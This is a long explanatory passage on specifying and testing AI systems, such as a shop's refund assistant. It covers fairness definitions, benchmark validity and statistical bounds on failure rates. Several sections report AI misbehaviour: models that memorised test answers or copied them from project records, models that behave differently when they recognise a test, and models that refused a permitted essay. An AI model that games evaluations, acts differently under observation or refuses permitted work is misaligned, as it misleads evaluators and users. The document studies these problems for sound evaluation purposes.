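With $b$ at 1 in 10,000, an oracle that misses half of all violations supports a bound of only 1 in 5,000. If it misses nine in ten, the bound is 1 in 1,000, or 200 wrong answers a year instead of 20. If it misses every violation, there is no bound. The shop can estimate $m$ only by having people look for violations that the oracle accepted, which is slow when violations are rare. Also, $m$ is an average, so a low value doesn't protect the customer with the shoes if the oracle catches most invented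 terms but misses every wrong product.

Miss rates can be high. Rosa, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation*, used a language model to check whether formal planning problems matched their English descriptions. When they inspected 24 of its verdicts by hand, they agreed with 13. The model had accepted 3 of the 7 unfaithful problems and rejected 8 of the 17 faithful ones. The sample is far too small to estimate $m$ reliably, but the result is discouraging for using the model as an oracle.

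### Fairness has several exact definitions

Even with a perfect oracle, someone must specify which property to judge, and some properties have several exact definitions that can't all hold at once. Fairness is the best-known example.

Suppose the shop adds a filter that flags refund requests that fall outside the policy, and the assistant turns these down. Some customers write in English and some in Spanish, and the shop wants to treat both groups fairly. Four quantities matter for each group:

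- The base rate $p$ is the share of requests that really are outside the policy.
- The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of those invalid requests that the filter flags.
- The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of valid requests that it flags by mistake.
- The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged requests that really are invalid.

Requiring any of the last three to be equal across groups is a reasonable definition of fairness. Equal PPV means a flag is equally likely to be correct whoever wrote the request. Equal TPR means the filter catches invalid requests equally well in both languages, and equal FPR means customers with valid requests run the same risk of losing their money.

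These quantities are connected. Among $N$ requests, the filter correctly flags $\text{TPR}\times pN$. Since a share PPV of all flags is correct, the number of mistaken flags is the number of correct ones times $(1-\text{PPV})/\text{PPV}$. Dividing this by the $(1-p)N$ valid requests gives

$$\text{FPR}=\frac{p}{1-p}\times\frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}}\times\text{TPR}$$

Now suppose half of the Spanish requests and a fifth of the English ones are invalid, perhaps because the policy exists only in English. The shop tunes the filter so that PPV and TPR are both 0.8 in each group. For 1,000 requests in each language, the numbers are as follows.

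| | Spanish | English |
|---|---|---|
| Invalid requests | 500 | 200 |
| Valid requests | 500 | 800 |
| Invalid requests flagged | 400 | 160 |
| Valid requests flagged | 100 | 40 |
| False-positive rate | 0.20 | 0.05 |

A customer with a valid request is four times as likely to be refused if she writes in Spanish, although the filter is equally good in both languages by the other two definitions. If the shop lowers the Spanish FPR to 0.05 and keeps the TPR at 0.8, the PPV rises to 0.94, so a flag is more likely to be correct in Spanish than in English. If it keeps the PPV at 0.8 instead, the TPR falls to 0.2 and the filter misses most invalid Spanish requests. When base rates differ, all three measures can be equal across languages only if the filter never flags a valid request or never catches an invalid one.

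Alexandra Chouldechova published this identity in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact* (2017), after a dispute about COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to estimate whether defendants will reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that, among defendants who did not reoffend, the tool had rated 44.9% of black defendants and 23.5% of white defendants as higher risk. Its developer replied that the scores predicted reoffending about equally well in both groups. Both claims could be true because the recorded rates of reoffending differed between the groups.

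Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a related result for risk scores in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016). They considered two requirements: a score of 70% should mean a 70% risk in every group, and people with the same outcome should receive the same average score regardless of group. No score can meet both requirements unless prediction is perfect or the groups have equal base rates.

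The usual view is that fairness can still have a specification if a deployment openly chooses one definition and gives its reasons. For the shop, equal FPR seems the most sensible choice, because a customer who is wrongly flagged loses her refund, while a missed flag costs the shop a little money. A hospital that screens for a disease might choose equal TPR, since the serious harm there is a missed case. People who prefer another definition will still object, but they can see which one was chosen and why.

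This reply is persuasive as long as the operator chooses before seeing the results. Otherwise, a vendor can measure all three and report whichever one its system satisfies. The shop could also translate its policy into Spanish, which might bring the base rates together and remove most of the conflict.

### Can language models write the specifications?

Few people can write formal specifications, so researchers have tried using language models to write them. Much of this work uses PDDL, a language for describing planning problems to software that searches for a plan. A PDDL problem lists the objects, the starting state and the goal. It relies on a separate domain file, which defines the possible actions and the vocabulary for describing states.

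Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Planetarium*, tested how well models translate English into PDDL problems. A typical description has three blocks in two towers, with the goal of turning each tower upside down. To compare a model's translation with the correct one, their program turns each into a graph of objects and facts, and adds any facts that the goal implies but leaves out. It then searches for a matching of objects that makes the two graphs identical. They proved that this method accepts a translation exactly when the two problems are equivalent.

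OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote well-formed PDDL 96.1% of the time, and a planner could solve 94.4% of its problems, but only 24.8% described the intended task. The best model that Zuo and colleagues fine-tuned got this right 34.2% of the time. Checking only whether the file loaded and a planner found a plan would have missed most of the errors.

Dantas and colleagues still cite these two figures in 2026 as evidence that specification is the bottleneck, but the figures are for models from 2024. Rosa and colleagues have tested newer models on about 60 Planetarium problems, letting each model revise its answer up to twice after feedback. The ranges in the table cover runs with and without a worked example in the prompt.

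| Model | Correct at first attempt | Correct after revisions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (2024) | 24.8% | Not tested |
| Gemma 2 27B, fine-tuned (2024) | 34.2% | Not tested |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 18–40% | 27–42% |
| GPT-5.5 | 93–97% | 93–98% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 97–98% | 100% |

The comparison isn't exact, since Zuo and colleagues used a much larger test set. But GPT-4.1-mini, a small model, scored about as badly on the 60 problems as GPT-4o had on the full set, so the sample was probably not much easier. The 2024 scores also made models look worse at understanding the English than they were, because many errors came from adding object types, which are common in PDDL but absent from the versions of the domains in the test.

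The strongest models have nearly solved this benchmark, but it covers only three simple domains, its descriptions come from templates, and people had already written the domain files. Rosa and colleagues also tried problems that involve durations and quantities. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 produced versions of these that passed every automatic check 93% to 100% of the time, but only 7% to 25% matched the reference version. Two different files can describe the same task, so a mismatch doesn't prove an error, and nobody knows how many of these translations were right.

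Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood (2026), in *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL*, tested models on goals written in something closer to ordinary language. They work for Filuta AI, a company that tests video games, and collected 90 goals from its employees, more than half of them from people who had never used PDDL. Half of the goals were deliberately impossible to express in the available vocabulary, and the correct response to these was to report that. Six models from 2025 were correct on 92% to 96% of the goals.

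Each model still wrote a formal goal for two to four of the 45 requests that had no correct translation, and this kind of error should worry the shop most. The models made many more of these errors before Balyo and colleagues added examples to the prompt showing why a goal might be impossible to express. If the shop asked a model to formalise "treat customers generously", the model should report that the shop's vocabulary has no term for generosity, because a plausible formula about something else would be worse than no formula.

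### Proofs of the wrong property

A faulty specification is dangerous because an incorrect program can still pass verification. Suppose customers may return shoes up to 30 days after delivery, but a program calculates the deadline from the order date. A correct specification would expose the bug. A weak one, such as "the deadline falls after the order date", would let the program pass. So would one copied from the program itself, such as "the deadline is 30 days after the order date".

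In *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that language models make both errors. They gave GPT-5.5 and two other models 1,403 short C programs from programming contests, 903 of them wrong, each with its task description. The models had to write a formal specification for each program without knowing whether it was correct. Some wrong programs then passed verification because the specification was too weak or the model had followed the code instead of the task. Asking the model to work out the requirement before it looked at the code did not fully solve the problem.

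Wang and colleagues also tried HoarePrompt, in which a model reasons in ordinary language about what the program does at each step. HoarePrompt was better than the formal method at predicting whether a program met its requirement, although it does not prove anything. A formal proof is only as informative as its specification, and here a model had written the specification after reading the code under test.

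Checking specifications has therefore become a research problem. In *claimcheck*, Amster, Baker and colleagues (2026) assembled 3,234 pairs of a plain-language requirement and a formal statement, labelled by whether the two match. A proof of a narrower property than the author wanted is, in their words, "worthless but passes every check". Their tool also translates the formal statement back into ordinary language, which would let someone who can't read logic compare it with what they asked for.

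Another approach is to test the specification on concrete cases. *AfterVibe* (2026) cites a benchmark called Verus-SpecGym, in which running specifications on examples caught errors that model judges had missed. *AfterVibe* itself counts a specification as correct if a model can use it to regenerate code that behaves like the original. This criterion works well for documenting a program that everyone already trusts, but a specification that described the shop's faulty deadline would also count as correct.

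### Rules for behaviour in plain English

Developers of language models also write specifications in ordinary prose. OpenAI's public Model Spec, for example, describes how the company's models should behave. Developers use such documents to train models and to grade their answers, so a contradiction in the text can end up in the model's behavior.

Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, searched for these contradictions. The team included researchers from Anthropic and Thinking Machines Lab. They drew random pairs from 3,307 values that Claude models express in real conversations and had models write requests that set the two values against each other, producing more than 410,000 scenarios. In one, a user with a board meeting in 30 minutes wants a paragraph promising, with no caveats, that a move to the cloud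 will halve IT costs. Twelve models answered the scenarios, and another model scored how strongly each answer favoured each value. The answers diverged substantially in over 70,000 scenarios.

Zhang and colleagues then checked the answers of five OpenAI models against OpenAI's own specification, with three models judging by majority vote. All five failed the check in 9.7% of the scenarios where they disagreed most, compared with 0.7% of those where they largely agreed. If five very different answers all break the rules, there may be no answer that follows them. In some cases, a rule to assume that users mean well conflicted with limits on dangerous information, so a refusal broke the rule and an answer broke the limits.

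A shared failure doesn't always mean the rule is bad. All five models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good, although the specification requires them to present any viewpoint on request. Zhang and colleagues interpret this as a conflict with the rules on factual accuracy. But the models all come from one company and could equally have learned the same habit of refusing and broken a fairly clear rule. The researchers designed the scenarios to cause conflict, so the 70,000 cases don't show how often ordinary users encounter such conflicts.

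Disagreements between judges can also reveal gaps in the specification. Claude Sonnet 4 found problems in 48.1% of the answers, while OpenAI's o3 found them in 35.5% and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 36.5%. Their agreement, corrected for chance using a version of κ for several judges, was 0.42. In one case, a parent wanted a homeschool science course without evolution or climate change, and the model supplied it. o3 accepted the answer because everything in it was true, but Claude rejected it because leaving out established science made it unreliable. The specification requires factual accuracy but leaves unclear whether an omission violates that requirement. Until its writers decide, the measured compliance rate depends partly on which model is judging.

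The shop's instructions could easily contain the same flaw. If the prompt includes both "be flexible with loyal customers" and "state only terms in the policy", the assistant can't obey both when a customer of ten years asks to return shoes on day 31. The shop could copy the method on a small scale by generating messages that put two instructions in conflict, collecting answers from several models, and reading the cases where the answers differ.

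### One framework or many small specifications

Even if the shop writes separate specifications for invented terms, fairness and privacy, it may find that no system it can afford satisfies them all. Bui and von der Wense's adapters had side effects on fairness, and VaultGemma's private training had side effects on factual accuracy. These conflicts are the best argument for the unified framework that Gupta and colleagues call for. If a theory could predict them, the shop would know what it was giving up before it paid for anything.

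Such a theory might contain results like the fairness identity, which shows exactly how fixing two measures determines a third. This is possible because all three are ratios of the same few counts. Explainability has no comparable definition, and researchers measure it in several ways. Brandl and colleagues also found no dependable relation between fairness and explainability on which to base a general law. The adapters' effect on fairness varied by group, so even a law that held on average might be wrong about the shop's Spanish-speaking customers.

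The other option is to write narrow specifications, one deployment at a time. SCAI recommends specifications that are as close as possible to the real task, and argues that trust requires them to be correct and useful in the user's context. (It would also like them to be standardised, which pulls the other way.) The shop is in a good position to do this. It could put its policy into a table, with a row for each product type and condition, and then require the following:

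- Every refund term in an answer matches the row for that customer's product.
- If no row applies, the assistant passes the question to a person.
- The assistant correctly answers at least 90% of the questions that do have a row.
- The share of valid requests that the filter refuses differs by at most two percentage points between languages.

An oracle still has to read the answers, but this is much easier than judging whether a model is truthful in general. The trade-offs also become easier to handle, because the shop can test whether this system meets all four requirements at once without knowing how fairness and efficiency interact everywhere.

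Narrow specifications have drawbacks. Each business has to write its own, and a bookshop could reuse little of this one. They also leave out whatever nobody thought of. The existing lists of trust dimensions can help with this even without a theory, because someone who works through them will at least consider privacy and second languages. On balance, the narrow approach looks better for now, since a guarantee has to specify a particular system and its conditions anyway.

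The table also needs to be kept up to date. If the shop changes its policy on Monday and updates the table on Thursday, the assistant can satisfy the specification in between and still quote terms the shop no longer offers.

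## What benchmark scores can and cannot support

Suppose the shop sends its four requirements to a vendor, who replies that the model scored 98% on a public safety benchmark. A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a rule for scoring the answers. Vendors advertise such scores, and some industry schemes turn them into grades. To conclude from the score that its assistant is safe, the shop has to accept five premises:

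- The test measures the property the shop cares about.
- The test items are like the messages its customers will send.
- The scoring is right.
- The model did not see the items during training.
- The model behaves in a test as it does in use.

Even if all five hold, 98% may be too low. On 200,000 refund questions a year, a 2% failure rate means 4,000 wrong answers, and the shop was prepared to accept 20.

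### Construct validity

A typical safety benchmark contains requests for things like weapon instructions, and the model passes an item by refusing. A model that refuses them all can still invent a shop's return period, so the vendor's score measures a different property from the one the shop needs.

The mismatch is often harder to see. A test has construct validity to the degree that it measures the quality it claims to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) examined how well the field's benchmarks support that claim. The review started with 46,114 papers from six leading machine learning and NLP conferences between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and screening by GPT-4o mini reduced them to 522. Twenty-nine experts then read the remaining papers, kept 445 that introduced a benchmark, and recorded what each benchmark was supposed to measure,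 which tasks it used and how it was scored.

| Feature | Share of the 445 benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Defines what it is supposed to measure | 78.2% |
| Uses complete real-world tasks | Under 10% |
| Picks at least some items at random | 17.1% |
| Scores at least partly by exact match | 81.3% |
| Uses a language model as a judge, at least partly | 17.1% |
| Reports uncertainty or statistical tests | 16.0% |
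| Gives evidence of its construct validity | 53.4% |

Nearly half of the definitions (47.8%) were contested. Contested definitions were common among benchmarks for alignment (whether a model behaves as people intend), which often test qualities such as "harmlessness". Two harmlessness benchmarks could therefore score the same answer differently, and both scores would be correct under their respective definitions.

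The exact percentages are less reliable than they look. Two experts independently reviewed only 46 of the papers, with a chance-corrected agreement of 0.524. The review also omits benchmarks that companies publish without peer review. Neither problem is likely to overturn a figure as low as 16%.

A test can also be clearly defined and still reward something other than what it is meant to measure. In *Leaving the Barn Door Open for Clever Hans*, Pacchiardi, Cheke and colleagues (2024) trained very simple classifiers on 19 multiple-choice benchmarks. Most of these classifiers only counted words and pairs of words, so they couldn't do the legal or causal reasoning that the benchmarks were meant to test. They still predicted the right answers well above chance on several benchmarks. The paper reports only inconclusive evidence on whether language models use the same cues. A safety benchmark would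 have an equivalent flaw if its harmful requests all contained the word "bomb", because a model could get full marks by refusing any request with that word.

Psychologists test construct validity partly by checking that a test's scores agree with other tests of the same trait and disagree with tests of different ones. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, tried to do this for language models, using the scores of 4,395 open models on 19 sets of puzzles from the BIG-Bench Hard benchmark. In a standard factor analysis, a method for inferring a few hidden abilities from many scores, one factor accounted for 72% of the shared variation. Kearns argues that this factor mostly stands in for model size, since larger models do better at nearly everything. Other researchers had interpreted such a factor as general ability.

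Kearns's own model therefore includes size explicitly. The level of ability $k$ in model $j$, which has $n_j$ weights, is

$$a_{jk}=w_k\log n_j+\epsilon_{jk}$$

and a weighted sum of these abilities, plus an error specific to each set of puzzles, gives the score on a transformed scale. To test this, Kearns hid one set at a time, estimated the abilities from the other 18, and predicted the top fifth of the scores on the hidden one. The average squared error was 1.156, compared with 1.473 for an existing method. The difference was not statistically significant ($p=0.637$), and about 70% of it came from a single set of puzzles.

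This method is promising but has not yet produced a firm result, and none of the puzzles concerned safety. Tests can also agree because they share a flaw. All 19 sets were multiple choice, for example, so a model that was good at eliminating silly options would probably do better on all of them.

### Test items and real questions

A valid test of refund answers would also need the same mix of questions that customers ask. Suppose the assistant gets 1% of ordinary questions wrong and 11% of questions about gift cards. If a tenth of the test questions are about gift cards, the assistant scores 98%. In January, when gift cards might account for 40% of messages, the same assistant would be right only 95% of the time.

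*Establishing Trustworthiness* (2023), a position paper on evaluation in NLP, accepts that a benchmark can justify trust in a model for the task it covers. But people often use language models for tasks that no benchmark covers, where the expected performance is unknown.

Benchmark designers rarely sample from real use. Bean and colleagues found that 12.3% relied entirely on whatever data was easy to get, and another 27.0% did so in part. Their example is a maths exam that forbids calculators. Its questions use numbers that are easy to work with, so a model's score would not predict how the model handles larger ones. The shop would have a similar problem with questions written by its own staff, who know the difference between a refund and an exchange and usually mention the product.

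### When the judge makes mistakes

Many safety tests need a judge because a program cannot check a free-form answer against a single correct one. The earlier oracle calculation covered violations that the judge misses, but false alarms also matter. When failures are rare, false alarms can make up most of the failures the judge reports.

Suppose the assistant answers 100,000 refund questions and invents a term in 0.1% of the answers. The judge catches 80% of these failures and wrongly flags 1% of the good answers.

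| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Good answers | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
| All answers | 1,079 | 98,921 | 100,000 |

The observed failure rate is about 1.08%, more than ten times the true rate, and about 93% of the flags are false. Even a perfect assistant would score 99% with this judge.

A tester who knows the judge's error rates can correct for them. Let $v$ be the true failure rate, $s$ the share of failures that the judge catches, and $f$ the share of good answers that it wrongly flags. The observed rate is

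$$r=sv+f(1-v)$$

and solving for $v$ gives

$$v=\frac{r-f}{s-f}=\frac{0.01079-0.01}{0.8-0.01}=0.001$$

This recovers the true rate of 0.1%, but only because $f$ was exactly right. The numerator is the difference between two nearly equal numbers, so a slight error in $f$ causes a large relative error in the estimated rate.

| False-alarm rate the tester assumes | Corrected failure rate |
|---|---|
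| 0.9% | 0.23% |
| 1.0% | 0.10% |
| 1.1% | −0.03% |

If staff checked 1,000 good answers by hand, they would know $f$ only to within about 0.6 percentage points, which is six times the failure rate they wanted to measure. Getting within 0.1 points would take about 38,000 answers, and staff who read that many could count the failures themselves without the judge. The correction works much better for common failures. If the assistant failed 20% of the time, assuming $f$ is 0.9% instead of 1% would move the estimate only from 20% to 20.1%.

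For rare failures, it makes more sense for people to read the 1,079 flagged answers and discard the false alarms. Dividing the 80 real failures that remain by the catch rate of 0.8 gives the correct total of 100. Measuring the catch rate is still slow, because only about one in 5,000 unflagged answers is a missed failure.

The judge's error rates can also change when the assistant changes. *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology* (Dhar, Peng and Søgaard, 2026) reviews 257 papers on evaluation from 1981 to 2024 and reports, among other problems, that judging models are biased by the length of an answer. If an update makes the assistant wordier, the shop may have to measure $s$ and $f$ again.

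### Broken items in coding tests

Tests of programming ability ought to be easier to score, because a program can run the model's code and check the result. SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems, was for a time the standard measure of how well models write software. Each problem comes from a real bug report in a public project, and the model passes if its fix passes tests that it can't see.

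OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified in 2024 as a cleaned-up version of an earlier benchmark, after three experts reviewed each of 1,699 candidate problems. In February 2026 the company withdrew its support and explained why in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). At least six engineers had reviewed each of the 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently over 64 attempts, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of these problems. In one, the hidden tests required a function called `get_annotation`, which the problem description never mentions, so many correct fixes failed.

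OpenAI audited only problems that were difficult for its model, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. It amounts to about 82 of the 500 problems, or 16%. If no model could pass those fairly, the highest legitimate score would be about 84%. The best models had already reached 80.9%, so their remaining failures were weak evidence about their ability.

OpenAI told developers to use SWE-bench Pro instead, then audited it as well. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, published in July 2026, reports the audit of the benchmark's 731 public tasks. An automated filter flagged 286 as suspicious. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of these broken, and a separate group of engineers judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark was broken and retracted its recommendation.

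By then the best models were passing 80.3% of the tasks. If 30% were broken, then broken tasks that these models passed made up at least a tenth of the benchmark. Some of those tasks had tests too weak to detect an incomplete fix. On others, a model may have guessed the hidden requirement or memorized the answer.

OpenAI competes on these benchmarks, so it has an interest in how people read the scores. But it published examples of the faults in SWE-bench Verified that anyone can check, and some of the faults it found in SWE-bench Pro had made models look better than they were. Neither benchmark measures safety, but if experts missed this many errors in items that a program can score, safety benchmarks that depend on a judge's opinion probably contain many too.

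### Models that have already seen the test

Contamination occurs when test items, or close copies of them, get into a model's training data. The model may then reproduce an answer that it couldn't have worked out.

In *Pitfalls of Evaluating Language Models with Open Benchmarks*, Hasan, Babar and colleagues (2025) showed how far this can go by deliberately training small models on the test questions and answers. The tests came from the short version of HELM, a set of public tests from Stanford University with its own leaderboard. None of the models had more than 220 million weights. In one version, each model trained on nine of the ten tests and then took all ten. The table compares the leaderboard's best scores in May 2025 with the scores of a model with 69 million weights.

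| Test | Best on the leaderboard | Small model |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 80.9% | 88.5% |
| MedQA (medicine) | 86.3% | 86.5% |
| LegalBench (law) | 75.7% | 99.5% |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 95.6% | 98.0% |
| OpenBookQA (not in its training) | 97.2% | 0.0% |

The small model beat the best listed score on all nine tests it had trained on. Random guessing on OpenBookQA, which has four options per question, would have scored about 25%, so the model probably wasn't producing valid answers there.

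This is a worst case, and nobody would sell such a model. Hasan and colleagues also left out HELM's measures of bias, fairness and toxicity. The experiment proves that a model with almost no ability can get a top score, but it doesn't show how much contamination has raised any commercial model's score.

There is good evidence that commercial models have seen some test items. In its February audit, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models (GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash) about SWE-bench Verified. All three could reproduce parts of some problems or their solutions. Given only a problem's ID number, Gemini 3 Flash gave details of the description and the exact fix. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In its written reasoning for one of them, it referred to a parameter that the hidden tests required but the problem description did not mention.

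A model can also find the answers during the test. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the testing firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro from its rankings because some models were copying solutions from the projects' records of past changes.

### Behaviour under test

A model may also behave differently when its input looks like a test, which researchers call evaluation awareness. Test questions tend to be tidier than real ones and often lack details such as a customer's name or order history. The difference in behavior doesn't require any intention to deceive. If training rewarded extra care on inputs that looked like exam questions, the model may be more careful with those.

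Suppose the assistant invents a refund term in 1% of ordinary conversations but never in those it identifies as tests. If it identifies 90% of the test items, the measured failure rate will be 0.1%. Adding more items of the same kind would reduce the statistical uncertainty, but the estimate would stay near 0.1%.

In one SWE-bench problem, GPT-5.2's reasoning included the line "Hidden tests will check new behavior." OpenAI cites the passage as evidence of contamination. It shows that a model can treat a task as something to be scored, but not that the model would have written different code for a paying customer.

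The shop can make the test harder to distinguish from normal work by replaying real conversations with the usual prompt and order data, but it can't easily prove that the model no longer detects a difference.

### What the remedies repair

Keeping test items private is the obvious remedy for contamination, since developers can't train on questions they have never seen. Replacing the items regularly limits the damage if some leak. It also helps when a benchmark saturates, meaning that the best models all score too close to the maximum to be told apart. Scores on SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, so replacement may have to be frequent.

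But secrecy makes errors harder to find. OpenAI could audit the public part of SWE-bench Pro because it could read the tasks and their tests. With a private benchmark, the shop would have to trust the organisation that runs it, and a guarantee needs evidence that other people can check. Each new set of items can also contain new mistakes, as SWE-bench Verified did even though it was made to correct an earlier set. Scores can also leak information about private items if a developer submits many versions of a model and keeps the best one. Dhar and colleagues mention one countermeasure, the Ladder algorithm, which updates a public score only when a new submission clearly beats the previous best.

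Behavioural test suites address a different weakness, which is that one overall score can hide a simple and serious failure. Marco Tulio Ribeiro and colleagues introduced the best-known version, CheckList, in 2020, borrowing the idea from the small tests that programmers write for each part of their software. It has three kinds of test, which the shop could adapt as follows:

- **Minimum functionality:** the assistant answers a plain question about shoes with 30 days.
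- **Invariance:** changing the customer's name or adding a typo does not change the return period.
- **Directional expectation:** if the policy covers only unworn shoes, adding "I've worn them twice" changes the answer from yes to no.

Testers can generate thousands of such messages from templates, and a failure points to a specific fault that an engineer can try to fix. This method partly solves the construct validity problem, since somebody has to decide in advance what the assistant should be able to do. But the templates cover only the faults testers thought of. The pass rate also doesn't estimate how often the assistant fails in use, because real customers don't write from templates.

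Error bars show the uncertainty that comes from testing a limited sample of items. If a model scores 98% on 500 items, the usual 95% interval runs from about 96.8% to 99.2%, so a rival model that scored 97% may be just as good. More benchmarks should report this interval, since it takes almost no effort to compute. But it assumes that the items are a random sample of the questions that matter, and it doesn't account for mistakes by the judge, broken items or contamination. In the example with 100,000 answers, the observed failure rate of 1.08% would have an error bar of less than 0.1 percentage points, and the true rate of 0.1% would be far outside it.

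The eight-part validity checklist by Bean and colleagues requires benchmark designers to explain their choices. Designers should define the quality they want to measure, keep other abilities from affecting the score, choose representative items, and state the limits of any data they reuse. They should also prepare for contamination, compare models statistically, analyse the models' errors, and argue for the benchmark's validity.

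Bean and colleagues apply the checklist to GSM8K, one of the tests in the HELM experiment. They judge it generally valid for school maths. But its designers published no analysis of errors and kept no items private, and models did markedly worse on similar new questions written by other researchers. Bean and colleagues also warn against treating a score in school maths as evidence of logical reasoning in general.

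This kind of scrutiny is useful, and a vendor who can't answer the questions probably shouldn't advertise the score. But a completed checklist is only the designers' account of their own work. Checklists are also incomplete. Dhar and colleagues sorted past criticism of evaluation methods into 22 concerns and found that the checklists institutions give researchers leave out many of them.

Even with these remedies, a public score can't guarantee how well the shop's assistant will work, because the benchmark tested a system without the shop's prompt, its policy or the software that checks the answers. The score can still help the shop choose which models to try. A model that scores 60% where others score 98% is probably worse at that task, provided the others weren't trained on the answers, and the shop can leave it out. To choose among the rest, the shop would do better to run a few hundred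 randomly chosen messages from its own customers through the complete assistant and have someone who knows the policy read every answer.

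## Bounding failure rates from samples

Suppose the shop draws 300 messages at random from last month's conversations, runs them through the complete assistant, and finds no invented refund terms. The result is encouraging, but an assistant that fails once in a hundred answers would pass the same test about one time in twenty. If it answered 200,000 questions a year, it would give about 2,000 wrong answers.

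### What a clean test run proves

If the assistant fails with probability $p$ on each test, and the tests are independent, the chance of $n$ clean results in a row is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

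| Clean tests | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures this allows in a million conversations |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |
| 3 million | 0.0001% | 1 |

The shop's target of 1 in 10,000 therefore needs about 30,000 tests without a failure. The bound is an upper limit on the failure rate, not an estimate of it. After 3,000 tests without a failure, the bound is 0.1% whether the assistant never fails or fails once in 50,000 answers.

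The tests also have to be independent. If the shop takes 3,000 answers from only 300 conversations, they don't count as 3,000 independent tests, because an assistant that misreads a customer's order may get all ten answers in that conversation wrong.

### When the run contains failures

Charles Clopper and Egon Pearson published the standard method for runs with failures in 1934. If $k$ of the $n$ tests fail, the upper bound is the failure rate $p_U$ at which a result this good or better would have only a 5% chance:

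$$\sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{n}{i}p_U^{\,i}(1-p_U)^{n-i}=0.05$$

With $k=0$ this reduces to the rule of three. One failure in 3,000 tests raises the upper bound from 0.10% to 0.16%, and three failures raise it to 0.26%. If the shop finds one invented term, it needs about 47,000 tests instead of 30,000 to support its target.

The lower bound is the failure rate at which $k$ or more failures would have a 5% chance of occurring, and it is zero if no test failed. A two-sided 95% interval allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end, so its upper bound after $n$ tests with no failures is about $3.7/n$.

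Small samples give very loose bounds on failure rates. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) tested policies for deciding when Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, should answer a question. A policy passed only if the upper bound on its rate of one kind of error was below 50%. One policy made 8 errors in 22 cases (36%) and failed because its upper bound was 56%. Another made 6 errors and passed with an upper bound of 47%.

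### Reliability that testing can't reach

Ricky Butler and George Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) and Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini's *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993) applied this kind of reasoning to safety-critical software. Both concluded that testing alone can't establish very high reliability. Civil aviation allows its most critical functions about one catastrophic failure in $10^9$ hours. By the rule of three, showing this would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years. Testing a thousand copies at once would still take about 340 years.

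Butler and Finelli explained that redundancy doesn't remove the problem. Two programs that each fail once in 1,000 cases will fail together once in a million only if their failures are independent, and testing for independence takes about as long as testing the pair. The shop would face the same difficulty if it added a program to check the assistant's answers, because an oddly worded policy might cause both to fail.

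The 1993 conclusion applies only partly to language models. A test conversation takes seconds, and a company can run thousands at once, so a large developer could run three million. Checking the answers takes longer. At a minute each, one person would need 500 hours to check 30,000 answers and about 25 working years to check three million. A model could judge them faster, but its false alarms would far outnumber failures this rare.

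The shop can probably reach its target by testing, but a large developer that must rule out a catastrophic answer probably can't. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, note that deployed models process billions of queries a day. At that scale, a failure rate of one in a billion still means one or more failures a day, and the developer would need three billion tests without a failure to support even that rate. A new version of the model would also need new tests.

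### Certifying a model over a distribution of prompts

Testers who have no real conversations to sample from can define a distribution of prompts by writing a program that generates them at random. For the refund assistant, the program might pick a random product, phrasing and order date. The testers then draw a sample of prompts, judge the model's responses and compute a Clopper–Pearson interval, which bounds the average failure rate over everything the program could generate.

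*Certifying Counterfactual Bias in LLMs* (Chaudhary, Hu and colleagues, 2025) applies this method to bias. Its system, LLMCert-B, starts with two prompts that differ only in the group they mention, such as a man and a woman in the same profession. It adds the same random prefix to both, and a detector compares the responses. The specification is the probability that the detector finds no bias.

The prefixes came from three distributions. In the first, they were random tokens. In the second, they were made by mixing instructions from other jailbreaks into a well-known one and changing a few tokens at random. In the third, they were made by adding noise to a jailbreak's embeddings, which is possible only with open models. Each certificate used 50 samples and had a confidence level of 95%. The table shows the average bounds on the probability of an unbiased response for 250 prompt pairs about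 professions.

| Model | Unbiased without a prefix | Random tokens | Mixed jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 100.0% | 92–100% | 22–42% |
| GPT-3.5 | 99.5% | 92–100% | 44–67% |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 99.2% | 92–100% | 60–83% |
| GPT-4 | 99.8% | 92–100% | 80–96% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 99.6% | 93–100% | 92–100% |

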